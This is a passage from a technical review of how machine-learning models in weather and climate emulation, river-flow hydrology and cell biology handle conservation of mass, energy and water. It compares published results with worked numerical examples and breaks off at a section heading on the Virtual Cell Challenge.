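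The archived forecasts lack evaporation and precipitation for some models, so the researchers couldn't test the water budget itself. They compared each model's trends in water and energy with ERA5's trends over the same days, which also allows for imbalances in ERA5. The table gives six of the nine measures after ten days:

| Measure | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
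| Dry air drift (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 | – |
| Water drift (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 | – |
| Energy drift (% per day) | −0.0101 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | +0.0029 | – |
| Finest scale kept (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Excess wind imbalance (m/s) | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | −0.50 | +28.79 |
| Excess vertical imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −11.9 | −33.6 |

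The energy drifts can matter even though they look tiny. The atmosphere holds roughly 2.5 billion joules per square metre, so Pangu-Weather's drift amounts to a loss of about 5 W/m², more than the roughly 4 W/m² that doubling carbon dioxide would add. This cools the air by only about 0.4 °C over a ten-day forecast, but a steady error of this size would be serious in a climate simulation.

HRES also lost energy, at about 3 W/m². GraphCast's total energy stayed closer to ERA5's, but its winds lost most of their detail. The finest scale in the table is the wavelength below which a forecast keeps less than half of ERA5's kinetic energy. GraphCast's grid allows a finest scale of 112 km at best, but after ten days the forecast's finest scale was 1,127 km. Training on average error encourages this smoothing because a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the storm is missing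 and once where it shouldn't be.

Checking the energy budget can't reveal the lost detail because kinetic energy is a small part of the total. Air moving at 15 m/s has about 110 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, compared with about 250,000 joules of heat. If all the wind stopped, the total would fall by only about 0.05 percent.

NeuralGCM scored best on dry air, but this is weak evidence for its hybrid design. Its archived forecasts contain no surface pressure, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's. Surface pressure determines almost all of the calculated mass of air, so the score mainly reflects ERA5. NeuralGCM's stable level of detail is better evidence. It stayed at 315 km, the best score its coarser grid allows, for all ten days.

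FuXi has no conservation scores because its archived forecasts lack humidity. It did worst on wind imbalance, which compares the predicted wind with the wind that the pressure pattern implies. Away from the equator, the pattern implies a wind speed because the force from pressure differences nearly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation. Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect that FuXi adds artificial noise at fine scales, which would strongly affect this measure. If the difference in a pressure surface's height between two grid points 28 km apart is wrong by just 10 m, the implied wind at middle latitudes is wrong by about 35 m/s.

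On the balance measures, a model should match ERA5's imbalance rather than get as close to zero as possible. The vertical measure checks whether the thickness of a layer of air fits its temperature, and all the models had a smaller mismatch than ERA5. Some of ERA5's mismatch comes from real weather and some from the way its data are processed. According to Kasteleyn and colleagues, the AI models' unusually low values suggest excessive smoothing.

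### Right trends for the wrong reasons

A climate emulator can also reproduce a trend without representing what caused it. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) tested eight emulators from a project that gave every model observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, but no carbon dioxide, ozone or aerosols. The models were trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, leaving 2015 to 2024 for testing.

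The emulators' estimates of land warming varied widely. ERA5 shows a rise of 0.96 °C from 1981 to 2014. Most simulations from physics-based models showed warming of 0.63 to 1.06 °C, while those from the emulators ranged from a cooling of 0.28 °C to a warming of 1.18 °C.

The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, cooled in most of the emulators, as it did in reality. The real cooling came mainly from rising carbon dioxide, which helps the air there radiate heat to space, and from the loss of ozone, which absorbs sunlight. The emulators received neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as an input. Sea surface temperatures rose over the same years, so a network can learn to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. It would then probably predict stratospheric cooling even in an experiment that warmed the seas and left carbon dioxide unchanged.

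One emulator, cBottle-1-3, reproduced the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator that repeats roughly every 28 months, only in the years it was trained on. Its correlation with ERA5 was 0.98 during those years and −0.1 afterwards. The sea surface doesn't drive this cycle, and cBottle-1-3 generates each state separately from the date and the sea surface temperature, so it cannot carry the cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it was retrieving the winds that had accompanied similar sea temperatures in its training data.

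In two other emulators, the southern jet stream moved towards the pole, as in ERA5, but the temperature contrast between the subtropics and Antarctica did not strengthen as it normally does with this shift.

Disagreement with the record can also be hard to interpret. In ERA5, the lower tropical atmosphere became drier until the 1990s, and most emulators didn't reproduce the overall drying trend. But two other reanalyses don't agree with ERA5 on this trend, and the drying may be an artefact of changes in the observations.

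None of these errors has to break a conservation law. A model can conserve energy exactly and still cool the stratosphere for the wrong reason. A better test is to change one input while holding the others fixed. Baxter and colleagues did this with a separate version of ACE2 that takes carbon dioxide as an input. When they held carbon dioxide constant, the land stopped warming even though the seas still warmed. In physics-based models with greenhouse gases and other outside influences held constant, the warming seas still produced about two-thirds of the land warming.

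### An energy constraint when carbon dioxide quadruples

Clark and colleagues studied the same problem using emulators of SHiELD. They could check the emulators' results against the right answer by running SHiELD itself with any combination of sea temperature and carbon dioxide.

An earlier emulator, ACE2-SOM, had been trained only on climates in which the ocean had already adjusted to the level of carbon dioxide. When the group suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the ocean warmed slowly, as it should, but the lower atmosphere jumped to its final state within about 90 days. The water vapour in the air increased by almost 10 mm. The latent heat in that vapour is equivalent to an inflow of more than 3 W/m² throughout the 90 days, and the emulator's energy budget did not balance.

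The water corrector then introduced another error. It always balances the water budget by changing precipitation, whichever term is wrong. In the model's predictions, the air gained water much faster than evaporation supplied it, so the corrector cut precipitation. Global precipitation fell by almost 1 mm per day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD.

Clark and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. One was a corrector for energy, which shifts the temperature everywhere by

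δT = [Δt (F + H₀) − ΔE] / c

F is the net flow of energy into the air, ΔE is the predicted change in the air's energy over the time step Δt, and c is the energy needed to warm the air above one square metre by one degree. H₀ is SHiELD's unexplained 1.13 W/m², so the corrector reproduces the reference model's imbalance instead of enforcing exact conservation. If the predicted energy rises 5 W/m² too fast for six hours, the corrector cools every point by about 0.01 °C.

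The other remedy was more varied training data from nine new SHiELD simulations. In these simulations, the seas warmed steadily while carbon dioxide changed every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value.

| Training | Response to quadrupled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Old kinds of data, no energy corrector | too fast |
| Old kinds of data, energy corrector | slower, but still too fast |
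| Varied data, no energy corrector | close to SHiELD |
| Varied data, energy corrector | close to SHiELD |

The varied data made a far larger difference than the energy corrector. The corrector couldn't repair the response because it uses the predicted energy flows even if they are wrong, and applies the same temperature change everywhere. With the varied data, the model approximately conserved energy even without the corrector. Nothing had required this, so it is useful independent evidence that the network had learned a realistic response.

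In an experiment that raised all sea surface temperatures by 4 °C without changing carbon dioxide, an earlier version of ACE2 had predicted that the land would cool. The final emulator matched SHiELD's pattern of warming with a typical error of 0.22 °C, and the energy corrector again made no clear difference.

Conserving energy didn't always keep the emulator stable. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the water in the stratosphere dropped almost to zero around year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years, even though the corrector was active throughout. Clark and colleagues don't know the cause, but their tests suggest it was neither the corrector nor the new data.

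### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

Emulators can also be tested on past climates. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator on a simulation of the preindustrial climate. They then gave the emulator the sunlight, winds and surface heating from a simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the seasons differed because of the Earth's orbit.

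This climate was new to the emulator but not strictly out-of-distribution. In every region, at most 0.01 percent of the ocean's temperatures and salinities fell outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7 percent in a simulation of warming from carbon dioxide. The test therefore shows whether an emulator responds correctly to a new combination of values like those in its training data.

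The emulator captured the change in the seasons well. In the upper 500 m of the Pacific, its pattern correlated at 0.87 with the reference simulation, although the changes were only about two-thirds as strong. A network given the surface conditions but not the state of the ocean reached only 0.27, so the emulator did more than copy the surface.

The emulator did much worse on the long-term change in temperature. The correlation was 0.37 in the top 200 m and 0.01 between 200 and 1,000 m, and the emulator missed a broad cooling across the globe. Subel and Zanna attribute this to a known difficulty with slow changes in the deep ocean.

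A heat budget suggests that the test itself may be partly responsible. The emulator started from the warmer pre-industrial ocean but received surface heating from a mid-Holocene ocean that had probably almost settled. The heat a settled ocean gains over a year nearly equals the heat it loses. Under that heating, a model that conserved heat perfectly could move heat between the upper and deep ocean, but could not cool overall. Adding up the surface heating would show how much the emulator's ocean should have cooled overall.

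Subel and Zanna compared versions of an emulator from different stages of training and found that a version's test error on the training climate did not predict how well it responded to mid-Holocene conditions. In their 2026 review, Beucler and colleagues describe a similar problem with ACE2, where the version with the lowest short-range error did not necessarily have the most accurate climate. They recommend running long simulations during development, and say that checks of energy, mass and water budgets would be valuable additions to future comparisons of climate emulators.

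### Water that the budget doesn't follow

Even a complete set of atmospheric budgets does not cover the land. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) compared three versions of ACE2, including Clark and colleagues' emulator with the energy corrector, with their training data. The emulators largely reproduced the frequency of very hot days, including an excess inherited from SHiELD.

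But evaporation in the emulators depended little on past rain. After heavy rain, soil stays wet and keeps supplying water to the air for weeks. In summer, the correlation between evaporation from land and the rain that fell two to four weeks earlier is 0.078 in SHiELD and 0.043 in ERA5. The correlations are small because evaporation also depends on each day's weather, but almost all of the link passes through soil moisture. The emulators reproduced only 17 to 23 percent of the link, and Zhang points out that they have no variable for soil moisture.

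An emulator could keep evaporating water from soil that has had no rain for weeks, and the atmosphere's water budget would still close, because it includes the water that rises from the ground but not the water left in the soil. This error matters for forecasting droughts and heat waves, because dry soil makes hot weather hotter.

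## River-flow models and water budgets that do not close

River-flow models predict how much of the rain and snow that falls on a catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river, reaches that point and when. Water is conserved exactly in a catchment, but hydrologists measure only some of it. Over any period, the budget is

P = Q + E + ΔS + U

P is precipitation, Q is river flow and E is evaporation, including the water that plants give off. ΔS is the change in water stored as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. U is everything unmeasured, such as groundwater that seeps into a neighbouring catchment, and is negative if more water seeps in than out. All the terms are in millimetres of water spread over the catchment.

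Hydrologists mostly estimate evaporation and seepage rather than measure them, and their precipitation measurements can be biased. Gauges sample only a few points, and wind blows some of the rain and a larger share of the snow past their openings.

### A catchment with a tenth of its rain missing

Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year, of which 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm flows down the river. Storage doesn't change and nothing seeps away. The gauges record only 900 mm, so a model that conserves the recorded water has to get something else wrong:

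| | Rain | Evaporation | River flow | Change in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Conserving model with the right evaporation | 900 | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Conserving model with the right flow | 900 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Conserving model with both right | 900 | 600 | 400 | −100 |

In the second row, a 10 percent error in the rain becomes a 25 percent error in the flow, because the flow is only 40 percent of the rain. In a dry catchment where 10 percent of the rain reaches the river, the same error would leave no flow. The model in the last row drains a metre of water from the ground every ten years.

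A model that does not have to close the water budget can learn that 900 mm of recorded rain goes with 400 mm of flow. Its predictions can be accurate as long as the gauges keep missing the same share of the rain. If better gauges record the full 1,000 mm, a model that has learned this ratio will predict 444 mm of flow instead of 400 mm.

### A memory that holds water

The most widely used neural network for river flow is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads the weather one day at a time, typically for a year, and predicts the flow on the last day. Its memory is a list of numbers c, called the cell state, which it updates every day:

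c_t = f c_{t−1} + i g
h_t = o tanh(c_t)

The network calculates the gates f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, from the day's weather and its own previous output h. The gates control how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new information g enters, and how much of the memory affects the output. A final layer converts h into a flow.

The cell state is not an amount of water. If f is 0.9, a cell state of 10 falls to 9, and the model doesn't move the missing unit anywhere else. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) explains that a cell state can be treated as a store of water only if it changes by inflow minus outflow.

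Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, redesigned the network to meet this condition. Their mass-conserving LSTM takes the day's precipitation x in millimetres and calculates

m = R c_{t−1} + i x
c_t = (1 − o) m
h_t = o m

Each entry of i is the share of the rain that goes into one memory cell. The network calculates a positive number for each cell and divides it by the sum of those numbers, so the shares add up to 1. R is a table of how stored water moves between cells, and the network makes each of its columns add up to 1 in the same way. The output gate o then splits the water in each cell into a part that leaves and a part that stays. Temperature and sunlight affect the gates but add no water.

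For example, suppose two cells hold 30 and 10 mm of water, and 20 mm of rain falls. R keeps 90 percent of the first cell's water in place and 80 percent of the second's, and moves the rest to the other cell, which gives 29 and 11 mm. If the rain splits 70 to 30, the cells then hold 43 and 17 mm. With output gates of 0.1 and 0.2, they release 4.3 and 3.4 mm and keep 38.7 and 13.6 mm. These four amounts add up to the 60 mm of stored water and rain, as they would with any other weights, including those of an untrained network.

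The model must keep some of the released water out of the river. *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems* (2020), an early description of this design, proposes excluding some outputs from the predicted flow so that the network can estimate unmeasured losses. Hydrologists call such an output a trash cell. If the second cell above is the trash cell, the river receives 4.3 mm and the other 3.4 mm counts as evaporation or seepage.

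The trash cell greatly weakens the constraint. Training compares only the river flow with measurements, so the trash cell can take any leftover water. In the catchment with missing rain, the network can predict the right flow by discarding 500 mm instead of 600. Over many years, the constraint forces an error in the predicted flow only if the river carries more water than the rain gauges record. It can also cause errors in single storms, when a flood follows rain that the gauges missed.

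### Free and constrained networks on 531 catchments

The usual skill score for river flow is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the measured flow from its mean)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. On 447 US catchments, Hoedt and colleagues' network had a median score of 0.744, compared with 0.763 for an ordinary LSTM. The best traditional hydrological model, which also conserves water, scored 0.676.

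The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that neural networks that aren't forced to conserve mass might do better because the measurements don't balance. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, using 531 US catchments of up to 2,000 km² with largely natural flow. They used two precipitation datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ. Daymet tends to have more rain in the eastern half of the country.

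They compared an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM and the Sacramento model, a traditional model that represents a catchment as a set of connected stores. The two networks learned from all the catchments together, while the researchers calibrated the Sacramento model separately for each one. All three used data from 1999 to 2008 and were tested on the ten years before that. These are the median NSE scores:

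| Precipitation data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing closure harms overall skill, but the harm is small. With Daymet, the free network did better on a related score in 323 catchments and the constrained network in 208. With NLDAS, the constrained network did better in 282 and the free network in 249. The clearest evidence of harm is the drop in mutual information, which measures how much information a prediction gives about the measured flow. Enforcing closure lowered it from 0.40 to 0.37 with Daymet and from 0.39 to 0.37 with NLDAS.

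Beven's explanation accounts for little of the gap between neural networks and traditional models. With Daymet, the Sacramento model scored 0.12 below the unconstrained LSTM, but adding the constraint to the LSTM lowered its score by only 0.01. Most of the gap probably comes from the traditional model's other equations.

The Sacramento model predicted far too much flow in the east with Daymet but not with NLDAS, so Frame and colleagues concluded that Daymet probably overestimates the rain there. Yet both networks scored higher with Daymet than with NLDAS, because they had learned to offset a bias that varied from place to place and could use the other information in the data.

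The constrained network could do this too, probably because its trash cell can absorb surplus rain. Underestimated rain would be a harder test, since the network has no way to add water. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the network handles overestimated rain than of how it handles rain that gauges miss.

Conserving water also didn't guarantee accurate long-term flow totals. The Sacramento model conserves water, but its totals were less accurate than those of the free LSTM, which had no such constraint.

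### Snow, floods and drier years

The mass-conserving network's memory is in millimetres of water, so hydrologists can compare it with real stores. In one catchment, Hoedt and colleagues found that the sum of four memory cells had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the snowpack calculated by an established snow model, although the network had been given no snow data. This is encouraging, but a network with dozens of cells offers many combinations to choose from, so the result would be more convincing if the same cells also tracked snow in other catchments.

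The evidence on floods is mixed. Hoedt and colleagues reported that their network underestimated the highest 2 percent of flows by 14.7 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for the ordinary LSTM. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, ran a harder test on 498 catchments. They trained the networks only on years whose largest flood was of a size expected at least once every five years, then tested them on years with bigger floods. The constraint made the predictions worse, but both networks still did better than the Sacramento model.

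This surprised the researchers, who had expected an unconstrained network to fail to account for some of the water from an unusually large storm. They point out that a constraint can only reduce the range of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it makes a good function easier to find. Under-recorded storms could also contribute, because the constrained network can't release water that is missing from its rainfall data.

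A constraint should then be most useful when data are scarce, and *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* (2024) supports this. With three years of training data, the constraint made the results less dependent on the network's random starting weights in 85 percent of catchments. It also improved predictions in 67 percent of catchments when the networks were trained on the driest years and tested on the wettest. But each network was trained on a single catchment, and a referee objected that LSTMs need to be trained on many catchments to work well, so the constraint may have been compensating for poor training.

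Wet years are also only a partial substitute for a warmer climate. Suppose warming raises evaporation in the example catchment from 600 to 650 mm, so the river's flow falls from 400 to 350 mm. A network that still predicts 400 mm of flow and 600 mm of losses closes the budget. To predict the change, it must learn how evaporation responds to temperature, which conservation alone does not determine.

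### Networks that can add water

Several recent models let water in as well as out. *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* (2025) adds a gate G to the mass-conserving network, so that the water left in storage becomes

c_t = (1 − o − G) m

If m is 100 mm, o is 0.2 and G is −0.1, the network releases 20 mm and keeps 90 mm, creating 10 mm of water. A positive G removes water instead. On 531 US catchments, this network did better than the strict version but worse than an ordinary LSTM. Its advantage in the western states suggested that water was entering catchments there from sources other than the recorded precipitation.

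The extra water can also compensate for a fault in the model. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling* (2025) relaxed conservation in a simpler model, which improved results in 71 percent of catchments and raised the median skill from 0.72 to 0.76. The timing of the flow improved more than the total. The model had no explicit snow processes, and the added water partly stood in for melting snow.

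*Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the headwaters of the North Platte River in Colorado, where most of the flow comes from snowmelt. The network keeps a separate water budget for each square of a 4 km grid. The strict version discarded the most water around February, when evaporation is low and snow should be piling up. It then ran short of water in May and June and predicted too little flow. The relaxed version added water in those same two months.

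The strict version may have had no way to store the snow. It reads only 60 days of weather and starts each time with empty stores, so when it predicts the flow on 15 June, it has received no precipitation from before mid-April. The relaxed version reads 180 days. Wang and colleagues also tested networks that treat the catchment as a single unit, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Network | Days read (strict, relaxed) | NSE, strict | NSE, relaxed |
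|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, trained on this catchment | 60, 180 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Single unit, trained on this catchment | 60, 60 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Single unit, trained on 532 catchments | 365, 365 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With equal periods, relaxing the constraint helped the network trained on many catchments and hurt the one trained on this catchment alone. An ordinary LSTM with no constraint, trained on the 532 catchments, scored 0.76 and overestimated the total flow by 30 percent. The strict network overestimated it by 17 percent and the relaxed one by 10 percent.

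Another approach keeps strict conservation and describes the movement of water in more detail. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) added downward drainage to a mass-conserving network. The change greatly improved predictions in dry and snowy catchments but made them worse where rain dominates.

### Finding the cause of a failed budget

A model's internal budget can be checked exactly. The precipitation it received must equal the water it released, discarded and stored, however inaccurate the gauges were, and any gap beyond rounding error is a fault in a model that is supposed to conserve water. Even the published equations of Wang and colleagues' strict network fail this check. Each day, they add a fraction of the fast store to a slow store but never subtract it from the fast one. If the fast store holds 100 mm and the fraction is 1 percent,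 the network creates 1 mm of water that day, unless the code handles the transfer differently.

A budget that uses measurements is much harder to interpret. In the example catchment, the recorded rain minus the true flow and evaporation leaves a residual of −100 mm. Suppose the uncertainties are 100 mm for rain, 20 mm for flow and 120 mm for evaporation, and the errors are independent. The uncertainty of the residual is then

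√(100² + 20² + 120²) ≈ 157 mm

The residual is smaller than this, so it is not a reason to reject a model that predicts 400 mm of flow. Forcing the budget to close could make a correct prediction wrong.

A more useful test is whether a model's water budget has a larger imbalance than the measured budget. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) applied this test to an ordinary LSTM that converts runoff from the land into river flow. Over nine years, the LSTM's flow matched the total runoff about as well as the measured flow and a physics-based model's flow did. The check was independent because the network had not been forced to conserve water, but it can't detect errors smaller than the imbalance in the data.

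The size and timing of a residual can help identify its cause. If a river carries more water over many years than the gauges record as precipitation, then the gauges are missing precipitation, groundwater is flowing in, a store such as a glacier is shrinking, or the catchment boundary is wrong. Evaporation can't explain such a surplus. If the residual changes sign with the seasons and roughly cancels over the year, a missing store such as snow is more likely. Adding up the water that a relaxed network creates and removes over a full year would help distinguish these cases.

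Frame and colleagues acknowledge that long climate simulations need strict conservation, because small unexplained losses in every catchment could eventually remove all the simulated planet's water. The correctors in AI climate models prevent such losses, but enforcing conservation in a river model with biased rain measurements may make its forecast worse.

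## Models of cell metabolism and gene expression

A cell takes in food, turns some of it into new cell material and releases the rest as waste. Biologists can check a model of the cell's metabolism against this budget and against the balance of atoms in each reaction. They have to rely on weaker checks for models of gene expression, the amount of RNA that a cell makes from each of its genes.

### Flux balance

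A genome-scale metabolic model lists the known reactions in an organism, often thousands of them. It stores them in a table called the stoichiometric matrix, S, with a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. An entry is positive if the reaction produces the substance, negative if the reaction uses it up, and zero otherwise. If v is the list of fluxes, the rates at which the reactions run, then the amounts of the substances change at the rate Sv. Flux balance analysis assumes a steady state, in which nothing piles up or runs out:

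Sv = 0

A small example has one substance, A, and three reactions. Reaction 1 brings A into the cell, reaction 2 builds it into new cell material, and reaction 3 excretes it. The matrix is then S = (1 −1 −1), and the condition is v₁ − v₂ − v₃ = 0. Suppose the cell can take in at most 10 units of A per hour:

| Uptake v₁ | Growth v₂ | Excretion v₃ | Sv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
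| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | −2 |

The condition rules out the last row, where the cell uses 12 units after taking in 10, but it allows any growth rate from 0 to 10. Real models have more reactions than substances, so the condition leaves many solutions open in them too. To get a single prediction, modellers add an objective, usually the fastest possible growth, which here gives 10, 10 and 0. In a large model, several solutions often meet the objective equally well, as *Simultaneous application of enzyme and thermodynamic constraints to metabolic models* points out. Modellers then usually choose the one with the smallest total flux, assuming that cells use enzymes sparingly. *MINN* calls this assumption an oversimplification.

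The prediction of full growth therefore comes from the objective, not the conservation law. Many microbes excrete partly used food when sugar is plentiful, as in the second row. *EINN* says conventional models miss this behaviour because they don't limit how much the cell's enzymes can process. The steady state is also an assumption, since a cell that stores A for later violates Sv = 0 but no physical law.

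### Matter and energy from nothing

Flux balance can't detect an error in the stoichiometric matrix S itself. If someone enters a reaction that turns one unit of A into two, the fluxes can still satisfy Sv = 0 while the model creates matter. *MEMOTE for standardized genome-scale metabolic model testing* (Lieven, Beber and colleagues, 2020) introduced a free test suite that checks for such mistakes.

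One group of tests compares the atoms and electric charges on the two sides of each reaction. This requires a chemical formula for every substance. Many models leave some formulas out, and reactions involving those substances then count as unbalanced even if they are correct.

Another test, which needs no chemical formulas, checks whether every substance could have a positive mass such that each reaction conserves mass. Suppose a model contains the reactions A → B and A → B + C. The first reaction implies that A and B have the same mass, so C would have to have no mass in the second. At least one reaction must therefore be wrong, whatever A, B and C are.

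MEMOTE also checks whether a model can make ATP, the cell's energy carrier, without any food. This can happen even if every reaction balances. For example, a cell might use ATP to turn A into B, and B might then slowly turn back into A by itself. If the model lets both reactions run backwards, A can turn into B without ATP, and turning B back into A makes ATP. The model can repeat this cycle to make endless energy. Counting atoms doesn't catch the error because it doesn't test which directions the reactions can run in.

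Lieven and colleagues ran MEMOTE on 10,780 models from seven collections. Models built automatically by modern software were consistent, but those in an older automated collection, Path2Models, were up to 50 percent inconsistent. Among published models, about 70 percent had at least one substance that could not be balanced. One such substance among thousands might have little effect on a growth prediction, but a cycle that makes ATP without an energy source is more serious, since almost everything a cell builds requires ATP.

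Some of MEMOTE's results are only warnings. In most collections, 10 to 30 percent of reactions were blocked, meaning they could never run at steady state. Blocked reactions may reflect gaps in what biologists know about the organism, so Lieven and colleagues do not treat them as a sign of a bad model unless their share is very large, for example above 50 percent.

### Neural networks with a metabolic model inside

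A model can pass these tests and still predict growth badly, because flux balance predictions depend on how fast a cell takes in each nutrient. Experimenters control the concentrations in the growth medium, and no simple formula converts these into uptake rates. Faure, Mollet and colleagues (2023), in *A neural-mechanistic hybrid approach improving the predictive power of genome-scale metabolic models*, trained a neural network to do this conversion.

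The standard solver for flux balance can't be part of a neural network, because training requires tracing how each output depends on the network's weights. Faure and colleagues replaced it with solvers that allow this. In their hybrid model, a neural layer computes an initial set of fluxes from the composition of the medium, and a mechanistic layer then adjusts them step by step towards a steady state. Training penalizes errors in the predicted growth rate and violations of the stoichiometry and flux limits, so mass balance is a soft constraint.

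Faure and colleagues report that their hybrids predicted growth better than ordinary flux balance analysis and needed far less training data than a purely statistical network. One hybrid learned from 17,400 growth rates of the bacterium *E. coli*, covering 120 media and 145 disabled genes. But each growth rate is a single number, while a typical version of the network predicted 550 fluxes. Many flux patterns can give the same growth rate, as in the three-reaction example, so accurate growth predictions are weak evidence that the internal fluxes are right.

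The group also found a way to get exact balance. They trained a hybrid to imitate flux balance, froze it, and trained a new layer in front of it to convert the medium into uptake limits. An ordinary solver can then use those limits and enforce Sv = 0 to within its numerical tolerance. The neural network affects only how much food enters the cell, so it cannot make the cell create matter.

*dAMN* (Faulon, Dursoniah and colleagues, 2026) extended this work from a single growth rate to growth over time, including the delay before bacteria start to multiply. Its average R² was at least 0.9 for media the model had not seen. Growth curves tend to have similar shapes, so it would be useful to compare the model with the average curve from the training data on the same test. This kind of comparison has become the main one in research on gene expression.

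### Gene expression and the additive rule

In a typical gene perturbation experiment, biologists raise or lower the activity of one gene, then count the RNA molecules from all the other genes in each cell. Models that predict the results could let them explore far more genes and combinations than they can test in a laboratory.

The total amount of RNA in a cell is not conserved, because the cell can make more of it or break it down. Researchers often rescale each cell's counts to the same total, such as 10,000, which can make total RNA look conserved. A prediction that adds up to 10,000 reflects this convention rather than a biological law.

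*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. Five of the models, including scGPT and scFoundation, were foundation models, already trained on large collections of single-cell data. The main test used cells in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits.

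The simplest serious competitor was an additive rule:

y = y_A + y_B − y₀

y_A and y_B are the expression levels measured after raising the expression of gene A or gene B alone, and y₀ is the level in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If raising A increases a third gene's expression by 1 and raising B increases it by 0.5, the rule predicts an increase of 1.5 when both are raised. The rule uses no data on pairs, but every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error.

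The additive rule is hard to beat because it is usually almost right. Out of 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, only 5,035, or 4 percent, clearly departed from the sum. A good model would be most useful for these departures, called genetic interactions, and the additive rule can't predict any of them. But the deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted the same expression as in untreated cells. For most genes, three of the models made the same prediction for every perturbation.

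Another test asked for the effects of genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data. Here the baselines were the average response to all the training perturbations and a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Each row of G describes a measured gene with a few numbers, each row of P does the same for a perturbed gene, W holds the fitted weights, and b is the average. No deep-learning model consistently beat either baseline. The best results came from a linear model that took P from perturbations of a different cell line, so data on perturbations helped more than pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells.

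The comparison covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review the code, to guard against running the models incorrectly. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), an independent study from the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning methods.

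### Disputes about the score

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the negative results largely to the benchmarks' metrics rather than to the models.

One problem is that almost any perturbation can change a cell in similar ways, for example by putting it under stress. Suppose that perturbations on average change three genes by 2, −1 and 0, and that one particular perturbation changes them by 2.2, −1 and −0.2. Always predicting the average gives a correlation of 0.996 for this perturbation, even though the prediction uses no information specific to it. *Systema*, a framework for testing such predictions, used the average as a baseline on ten datasets and found that simple averages performed about as well as existing methods. A stricter score first subtracts the average from both the predicted and the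 measured changes. In this example, the measured changes become 0.2, 0 and −0.2, while the baseline's predictions all become zero.

Another remedy is to put every score on a common scale. *Diversity by Design* (2025) calibrates its metrics with a negative baseline that should do badly and a positive one that should do well:

calibrated score = (model − negative) / (positive − negative)

If the average response scores 0.30, a repeat of the experiment scores 0.80 and a model scores 0.45, the model has achieved 30 percent of the possible improvement.

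*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) argues that whether deep learning beats the baselines is a badly posed question. Across nine datasets, simple rules nearly solved about 40 percent of the test cases, while others had a reproducible response that the rules did not explain. Averaging over all the cases can hide an improvement on the difficult ones.

The strongest result in favour of large models, from December 2026, shows that deep learning can beat the average response as a predictor. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million cell profiles. CellGemma predicts how a response differs from the average, so it does not have to learn the average itself. In 32 tests, it recovered 49 percent of the achievable signal, compared with 33 percent for the average response and 31 percent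 for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

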